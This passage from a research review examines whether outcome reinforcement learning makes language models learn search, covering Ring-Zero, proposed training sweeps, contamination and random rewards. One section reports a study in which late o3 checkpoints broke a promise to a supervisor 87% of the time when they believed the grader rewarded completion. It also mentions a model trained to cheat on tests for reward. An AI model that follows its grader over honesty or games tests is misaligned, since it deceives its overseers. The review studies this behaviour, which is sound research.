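The word became rarer in the two smaller models and more common in the two larger ones. Size may not be the cause, because the further training includes more than reinforcement learning and Alibaba may have trained the sizes differently. Extrapolating from the smaller two would still have predicted the wrong direction for the larger two.

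### Self-verification at a trillion parameters

The largest zero-RL comparison is in *Ring-Zero*, by researchers at Renmin University, Ant Group and other institutions. They applied the same recipe to two Ling-2.5 base models, both of which use only part of their parameters for each token.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 104 billion | 1 trillion |
| Parameters used per token | 7.4 billion | 63 billion |
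| Training steps | 5,200 | 3,600 |
| AIME 2024 | 71.7% | 89.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 63.5% | 83.3% |
| Self-verification | Needed an additional reward | Appeared without one |

The larger model learned more in fewer steps. *Ring-Zero* also reports that it developed self-verification and "parallel reasoning", trying several approaches within one response and comparing the results. If these behaviors were new, they would be important evidence that reward can create search in a large enough model.

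The evidence for that is weak. As Kou and colleagues point out, *Ring-Zero* reports that such behaviors emerged but does not give their rate in the base model. The behaviors could have been rare before training and become common through reward, as in smaller models. *Ring-Zero* suggests something close to this, describing useful reasoning tokens as improbable in the base model and arguing that reinforcement learning cannot supply knowledge missing from pretraining. It also traces the trained model's swearing and phrases like "brain fart" to internet forums.

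The base model may also have seen many worked examples of checking before it received any reward. *Every Activation Boosted* describes a 600-billion-token mid-training stage for the previous generation, Ling 2.0, with added reasoning traces meant to "pre-activate" the models' reasoning. If the developers kept this stage for Ling-2.5, the trillion-parameter model could have learned verification from those traces.

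Self-verification doesn't require a trillion parameters, since the *TinyZero* model and Mistral-Small-24B both began checking their work without a special reward. The contrast between the two Ling models may therefore come from their pretraining, from the task, or from chance, as the main comparison has only one run at each size. The first stage of training also gave more weight to long correct responses, which have more room for checks.

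The sample responses vary in quality as evidence. In one, the model calculates how much liquid a partly filled tank holds and genuinely checks the result, using both a standard formula and an integral. The example of parallel reasoning is a problem about a bride who steps toward a church for each of ten red roses and back for each of ten white ones, in random order. The response starts from the assumption that she must get ten steps ahead, which has a 1 in 184,756 chance. It ends with 10/11, the chance that she is ever at least one step ahead, and a claim that several approaches agree. The published parts don't show how the model got from one interpretation to the other.

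The smaller model scored 86.2% on AIME 2024 after fine-tuning on responses from the trained larger model, compared with 71.7% after its own reinforcement learning. It could evidently carry out much of the larger model's reasoning but had not found it through trial and error. A small model's failure to develop a procedure under zero-RL is therefore poor evidence that the model is too small to use that procedure.

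Only the first stage of *Ring-Zero* resembles the small experiments. After that stage, the researchers fine-tuned the base model on shortened versions of its best responses and continued with further reinforcement learning, so the final model's behavior does not come from outcome rewards alone.

### A controlled question about o3

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, carried out the comparison of o3 versions that bears on the theory of reward-seeking. They wanted to know whether a model does what its developers intend or what it expects its grader to reward. The two look the same whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior, so the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader:

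1. They fine-tuned two copies of the same o3 checkpoint on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards completing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed.
2. They gave both copies a task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.
3. They compared how often the two copies broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Promise broken if the grader rewards completion | Promise broken if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
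|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

To check whether the late checkpoint had simply absorbed the documents better, Højmark and colleagues also used documents about coding style, such as a preference for double quotes, and tested the models on 14 sets of coding tasks. The models' sensitivity to the grader's preferences tended to rise during training. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, sensitivity stayed flat or changed comparatively little. Better absorption is therefore unlikely to explain the whole increase.

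The experiment is a good example of a controlled comparison on a frontier model. The two copies differ only in the documents, so the documents must cause the gap between them. The early and late checkpoints share the same pretraining, so the change between them must come from the later training. But that training also improved the model's other abilities, and the study covers one run without safety training, so it cannot show which part of the training made the model more sensitive to its grader.

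It also gives evidence about the model's goal, the part of the mesa-optimizer question that Countdown doesn't address. It doesn't give evidence about search, because a model could follow the grader's preferences through a simple learned rule, without comparing alternatives.

Højmark and colleagues also applied the method to gpt-oss-120b, an open model, and found an average shift of 33 percentage points toward the grader's preferences. The shift was 86 points in a version trained to cheat on tests for reward.

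### Other differences between small and frontier training

Model size is only one of the differences between a Countdown experiment and a frontier run. Frontier models also train in many environments at once, use tools, work on long tasks, train on reasoning traces before reinforcement learning, receive rewards from learned graders, and undergo far more reinforcement learning. Researchers have varied some of these factors more thoroughly than others.

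**Many environments.** Khatri and colleagues trained one model on mathematics and code together, and its accuracy on each followed a predictable curve. They describe this result as preliminary and suggest studying different mixtures. Frontier runs also cover far more than two subjects. If *Physics of RL* is right that variety favors general strategies, this added variety could matter a great deal for learned search.

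*Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* compares model sizes on tool use, and Jin and colleagues compared kinds of priming for web search. Tools could change what learned search looks like, because a model that can run code could solve four-number Countdown by writing a short program that tries all 1,152 paths. The program would then do the searching, and training would mainly have to teach the model when to write one.

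The evidence on longer responses is mixed. Khatri and colleagues found a higher ceiling when they raised the response limit from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens. In *Ring-Zero*, raising it from 16,000 to 32,000 for the 104-billion-parameter model nearly doubled the length of responses but brought little extra reward. The results may differ because of the weight *Ring-Zero* gave to long responses, since its models also wrote more and more on problems they already solved easily. Both comparisons concern a single response. When an agent acts, sees the result and acts again many times, one final reward has to cover many more decisions, and Khatri and colleagues left such tasks to future work.

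**Reasoning traces in earlier training.** Researchers have varied this difference most directly. Wang and colleagues edited the mid-training data of an OLMo-3 model, which changed which opening brought out its reasoning. Kou and colleagues compared many models with and without such traces, though they ran reinforcement learning only on models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. All four Qwen3.5 base models already write "wait", which the Qwen2.5 base models used in most small experiments almost never do. The older small models may therefore be a poor guide even to newer models of the same size.

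*Ring-Zero* replaced its fixed grading rules with a language model judge once the problems became harder. Because the problems and the training method also changed during the run, the judge's effect is unclear. Clay and colleagues obtained much larger gains on one problem with a language model grader, but that grader also gave partial credit for intermediate steps. A fair comparison would have the rules and the judge reward the same thing. The choice of grader matters because a learned grader can accept a wrong answer that looks convincing, and a model that searches could then learn to look for such answers.

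Khatri and colleagues provide the best evidence on how accuracy changes over long reinforcement learning runs. Their longest run took about as many GPU-hours as R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, which used 3.75% as much computation as its pretraining. Frontier laboratories have since used much more computation for reinforcement learning. OpenAI, for example, used more than ten times as much for o3 as for its predecessor, o1. Longer training can also change which habits a model acquires, as it did in the locked-chest game of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues.

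## Proposals for controlled sweeps on mid-size models

A sweep repeats one training recipe many times, changing a few settings according to a plan, to show what each setting does and whether its effect depends on the others. Several groups have called for such sweeps on reinforcement learning, and some have run parts of one. But nobody appears to have published a full sweep that tests when outcome reinforcement learning leads a mid-size pretrained model to search.

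### Published proposals

The plan most directly about learned search dates from May 2023, before R1-Zero and its cheap replications. In *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models*, tilmanr, rusheb and colleagues (2023) set out to train simple GPT-2-style models to find shortest paths through mazes, and to look for the search process inside them. They chose toy models because search would be easier to identify in them than in a pretrained language model, and because they had limited computing power.

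Zhao and colleagues call for more studies that train models from scratch, which they consider necessary, neglected and within reach of university groups. They ask, for example, which pretraining mixture leads to the best reasoning and how the answer changes with model size. Their results changed with model size, so a sweep that doesn't vary size could mislead.

Geodesic lists experiments that would test its toy model on real language models. In one, researchers would fine-tune a model to show a trait that doesn't affect its reward, such as calling software bugs "goblins". They would vary how many of the model's responses show the trait, apply reinforcement learning, and measure how much of the trait remains. Geodesic also suggests repeating runs from the same starting point to see how much the results vary. Both ideas would work for backtracking, though backtracking, unlike the trait in the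 first experiment, affects the reward.

Geodesic Research's main project studies misalignment, not search. The group prepares large open models with mid-training and fine-tuning, then applies heavy reinforcement learning to see which starting points are less prone to developing misaligned behavior. It mostly uses a 120-billion-parameter model, which is too large for most groups to retrain dozens of times. A project like this could test predictions from smaller sweeps.

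One published method lets experimenters control the starting point. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on responses from two invented characters. Alice answers questions labeled A and refuses those labeled B, while Bob does the reverse. After fine-tuning, the model answered as each character about half the time. Reinforcement learning on questions labeled A then made it almost always answer as Alice. Its accuracy on the same questions labeled B fell from 40% to zero. The pattern also appeared in Qwen and Llama models and in a 27-billion-parameter model. An experimenter could mix solutions with and without backtracking in the same way.

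Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' study of locked chests comes closest to a full sweep. Their 1,558 runs varied how rare switching was, group size, the amount of training and many details of the recipe. But their models had at most 85 million parameters and were trained only on the game. They propose testing a pretrained model next, and took a first look at OLMo-3-7B. Its final instruction-tuned version was too unreliable for reinforcement learning on the game. It won only 60% of the games in which the usual tool works, and nearly all its losses came from invalid moves.

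### From toy variables to training settings

Hubinger and colleagues named several conditions that should favor mesa-optimizers, and toy experiments have added others. Each has a counterpart in language-model training.

| Toy variable | Setting | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Task diversity | Number of puzzle families | Training on more families leads to more search on new ones |
| Run-time computation | Response limit | Search spreads only if a response has room for several attempts |
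| Search depth and branching | Puzzle size | Search spreads most on puzzles of intermediate size |
| Prior skill | Starting rate of backtracking | Models that rarely backtrack at first learn to search later or not at all |
| Network capacity | Model size | Larger models learn to search from rarer successes |

A puzzle family is a type of puzzle with its own rules, such as Countdown or Sudoku. Training on more families should favor search, because backtracking helps in both of these puzzles while looking for factors of the target helps only in Countdown. The total number of rollouts has to stay the same across runs, or the runs with more families would also get more training. *GlyphBench* (2026) offers 303 standard tasks that all have total rewards between −1 and 1, which makes them easier to combine. However, they are step-by-step games, so a model could explore by making moves instead of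 writing out candidates.

The response limit needs a separate test after training, with every trained model run at the same range of limits. A model that learned to search should solve more puzzles as the limit increases, while one that relies on heuristics should gain little.

Puzzle size should have its largest effect in the middle of the range, because a model can solve small puzzles by guessing and never earns a reward on puzzles that are far too large. Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing problems that a model usually fails in one attempt but sometimes solves in many, and choosing again as it improves. This is sensible for getting the best performance, but in a sweep it would change the puzzle size during the run, so it is better to fix the size and record the model's initial success rate.

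Adding a number to a Countdown puzzle increases both depth and branching. To change branching alone, an experimenter could allow only addition and subtraction. A four-number puzzle would still take three moves, but it would have 12 × 6 × 2 = 144 search paths instead of 1,152.

The prediction about model size is the least certain. *Learning to Program Retrievals* (2026) trained models to write programs that combine different document search methods. A 4-billion-parameter model almost immediately stopped using one of these methods, reranking, before the reward could reinforce it. An 8-billion-parameter model also dropped reranking for a while but later used it in nearly all rollouts. But in the locked-chest game, increasing the model's size from 1.3 million to 85 million parameters made no detectable difference to how many successes it needed. Larger models tend to start with more skill, so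 a fair test would first give all sizes a similar starting rate of backtracking.

### An illustrative sweep with 81 runs

Suppose a group trains a 3-billion-parameter model and varies three of the five settings.

| Setting | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle families | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Response limit in tokens | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Starting rate of backtracking | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

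There are 27 combinations. Running each with three random seeds, which change the order of the puzzles and the sampled responses, makes 81 runs. At the *TinyZero* price of $30 per run, the sweep would cost $2,430. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of one H100 chip at $2 per hour. At that price, the sweep would take 1,215 chip-hours, or about six days on a machine with eight chips. Varying all five settings would take 729 runs and cost about $21,900.

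The actual cost would probably be higher. If $30 pays for a run with a limit of 1,024 tokens and the cost is proportional to the limit, the 81 runs would cost about $2,800. A 30-billion-parameter model would cost at least ten times as much. Fine-tuning the starting models, testing the trained ones, and using puzzles with longer solutions would all add to the cost.

The three starting rates should cover the range in which the outcome changes. Suppose each run has 16,000 groups of four rollouts, and 30% of the responses that backtrack are correct. With a starting rate $p$, the expected number of groups containing at least one successful response with backtracking is

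$$E=16{,}000\times\left[1-(1-0.3p)^4\right].$$

This gives about 19 groups at a starting rate of 0.1%, 191 at 1% and 1,835 at 10%. In the locked-chest game, a run with 35 successful groups had an even chance of learning to switch. If backtracking followed the same curve, about a quarter of the runs that start at 0.1% would learn it, as would nearly all the runs that start at higher rates. The threshold for backtracking could be quite different, so a few trial runs should come first.

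Varying the settings together also shows how they interact. If a limit of 512 tokens left so little room that only 10% of the responses with backtracking succeeded, the 19 groups would become 6. At a starting rate of 1%, nine families would share the 191 successful groups, about 21 each. If backtracking transfers between families as switching did between obstacles, all 191 count toward the same skill, and nearly every run should learn it in every family. Without transfer, each family would have only about a one-in-four chance of learning it, so even a few runs should distinguish the two possibilities.

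Three seeds are too few to judge a single combination. If a run has a 50% chance of learning to search, three runs will all turn out the same way a quarter of the time. But each level of a setting appears in 27 runs. If half the runs learn to search at one level and 80% at another, the 30-point difference is about 2.5 times its standard error. A group could save money by running each combination once, for $810, and adding repetitions where the outcome seems to change.

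### What to measure

The basic measure is the set of states that a model visits in its text. Suppose the puzzle is to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, and a response tries 25 + 30 + 3 + 4 = 62, then 25 + 30 + 4 + 3 = 62, then 30 − 25 + 3 + 4 = 12, and then (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32. A program can detect that the second attempt repeats the first. It can also count the different candidates, the repeats, and how often the next attempt succeeds after a given number of failures.

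These counts don't depend on a language model's judgment of what looks like backtracking, but they require a parser for each puzzle family and miss candidates that the model never writes. Training can change how a model lays out its attempts, so researchers should report the share of responses the parser can read before and after training.

Transfer tests should use larger puzzles, solution patterns left out of training, and new puzzle families. Better accuracy on a new family is weak evidence of search if both families involve arithmetic, because the model may just be calculating better. The evidence is stronger if the model also visits more distinct states and repeats fewer failures.

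Causal tests, such as replacing the failed attempts in a response or switching off the heads that check results, would take too long for all 81 runs. They would be most useful on pairs of runs that reach the same accuracy but visit very different numbers of states, because one of the two may rely on heuristics or search internally.

Four controls would rule out the most likely alternative explanations:

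- Runs with random rewards show how much behavior changes when the reward contains no information.
- Runs that reward only the correct format show how much of the gain comes from the layout.
- Every starting model gets the same number of fine-tuning examples of similar length, with ordinary worked solutions in place of those that backtrack.
- The starting model makes many separate attempts, using as many tokens in total as the trained model uses in one response, while a program checks the answers.

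### Results that would count against extrapolation

A sweep can also test whether results on small models predict results on larger ones. Researchers could repeat part of it at 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, write down what they expect at 32 billion, and only then train the larger model. If they instead fitted a trend to all four sizes afterwards, they could explain almost any result.

The clearest evidence against extrapolating from small models would be an effect that reverses direction with size. For example, more puzzle families might increase search at 3 billion parameters and reduce it at 32 billion. An effect that depends more on whether the model is a Qwen or a Llama than on its size would also count against it. If the larger model reached the predicted accuracy while visiting far fewer states, the small models would still have been a poor guide to how it solves puzzles.

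If random rewards increased backtracking as much as correct ones, the sweep would have a more basic problem. It would measure how the training recipe changes backtracking that the model already does, whether or not that backtracking helps.

### Contamination and random rewards

One objection is that popular base models have already seen the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem exactly 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. It also gave the right answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, it never reproduced the rest of a problem exactly. This is strong evidence that MATH-500 problems were in its training data.

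A related objection is that Qwen models can improve even when the reward carries no information, as Clay and colleagues also found. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models often gained nothing from such rewards.

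Shao and colleagues trace the effect partly to GRPO's cap on changes in a token's probability. If the cap were 20%, a token with a probability of 0.9 could never reach its upper limit of 1.08, so the cap would limit only its decrease, at 0.72. A token with a probability of 0.1 would be limited in both directions, at 0.12 and 0.08. Random rewards push probabilities up and down equally often, so on balance the common token becomes more common. In Qwen2.5-Math models, the habit that grew was writing out code without running it, which rose from 65% of responses to more than 90%.

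Wu and colleagues argue instead that training brings out memorized answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, adds a third explanation, that stronger models benefit more. It describes the question as open because the studies used different prompts, caps and models. In experiments described in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), random rewards did not improve reasoning consistently and sometimes made it worse.

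A sweep can avoid this debate by using newly generated puzzles. When Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random arithmetic expressions that the model could not have seen, only correct rewards brought steady gains. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model. Countdown puzzles are as easy to generate as these expressions.

New puzzles rule out memorized answers but not habits learned in pretraining. If a base model already backtracks often, the cap on probability changes could alone make it backtrack more. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues avoided this by updating the model only once per batch of rollouts, so no probability had moved far enough for the cap to apply. A sweep could also update once per batch and keep the random-reward runs as a check.

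The sweep should also include at least one model family besides Qwen, because *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that even the newer Qwen3-8B gains substantially from incorrect rewards, while Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B do not. Repeating the 81 runs on a second family would bring the total cost to $4,860 at the *TinyZero* price.

### Unstable runs

Reinforcement learning on small models is erratic. Zhao and colleagues found GRPO less stable than PPO, with accuracy often collapsing briefly before it recovered. In the locked-chest game, 191 of 210 runs learned to switch either everywhere or nowhere, so an average over such runs describes an outcome that hardly any of them had.

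The best response is to report the share of runs that learn to search as the main result, and to publish the failures. Researchers should also let a stalled run continue instead of starting again. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that nine of ten seeds learned to switch when each had one long run. When they divided the same budget into eight short runs from the base model, only three of ten seeds had a successful run.

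Settings outside the sweep can also shift the results. In the same game, runs with lower learning rates needed two to three times as many successful groups. The recipe therefore has to stay fixed within each model size. Keeping it fixed across sizes is harder, because a learning rate that suits a small model may not suit a large one. Tuning the learning rate on separate puzzles beforehand would help, though the tuning could still account for some of the apparent effect of size.

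### Puzzles that are too narrow

The objection that puzzles are too narrow is harder to answer, because even nine families of puzzles are much more alike than the mathematics, programming and tool use in a frontier training run. A sweep could show that diversity increases search among puzzles without showing that the trend continues in frontier training. A failed prediction would be more informative, because the argument that diversity favors search would need revising if adding families had no effect on search even though backtracking helped in all of them.

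Puzzles also don't test which goal a model adopts, but an experimenter could adapt the method of Barzdukas and colleagues to do so. Suppose every training prompt states a target number and also ends with that same number. Fine-tuning would give the model a mixture of two habits, aiming for the stated target and aiming for the last number. Both would earn the full reward in training. A test prompt that ends with a different number would show which goal the model had adopted, much like the blue doors and red objects in the maze example. To find out whether that goal also guides the model's search, researchers would check which number the model compares its failed attempts with.

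### Open training histories

OLMo 3 partly addresses the problem of undisclosed training data. Ettinger and colleagues released the checkpoints, data and code for every stage of training, at 7 and 32 billion parameters. They also released problems for zero-RL after removing overlaps with the pretraining and mid-training data. Researchers can look for Countdown solutions and other worked searches in the training data, then compare what they find with how often the base model backtracks.

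Experimenters can also change the data. The finished base models have already trained on reasoning traces, so the checkpoint from before mid-training would be a better starting point if the experiment needs a low initial rate of backtracking. Experimenters could then run mid-training twice, once with traces that backtrack and once without, and apply the same reinforcement learning to both models. This would test the effect of pretraining habits more realistically than a short fine-tuning run.

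Mid-training the 7-billion-parameter model is affordable. Training the 32-billion-parameter model in full took about 56 days on 1,024 chips and cost $2.75 million. Its mid-training included two runs, each taking about a day and a half on 512 chips, including evaluation, so one run cost roughly $37,000. If cost is proportional to model size, a run at 7 billion parameters would cost about $8,000. Ettinger and colleagues also provide a sample with a tenth of the mid-training data, and a run on that sample would cost about $800.

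OLMo 3 cannot support the whole sweep alone. Its two sizes are not enough to fit a trend and then test it, and results from a single family could be specific to that family, as the random-reward gains were to Qwen. It would work best alongside models that come in more sizes. The OLMo runs would then show which results still hold when the training data is known.
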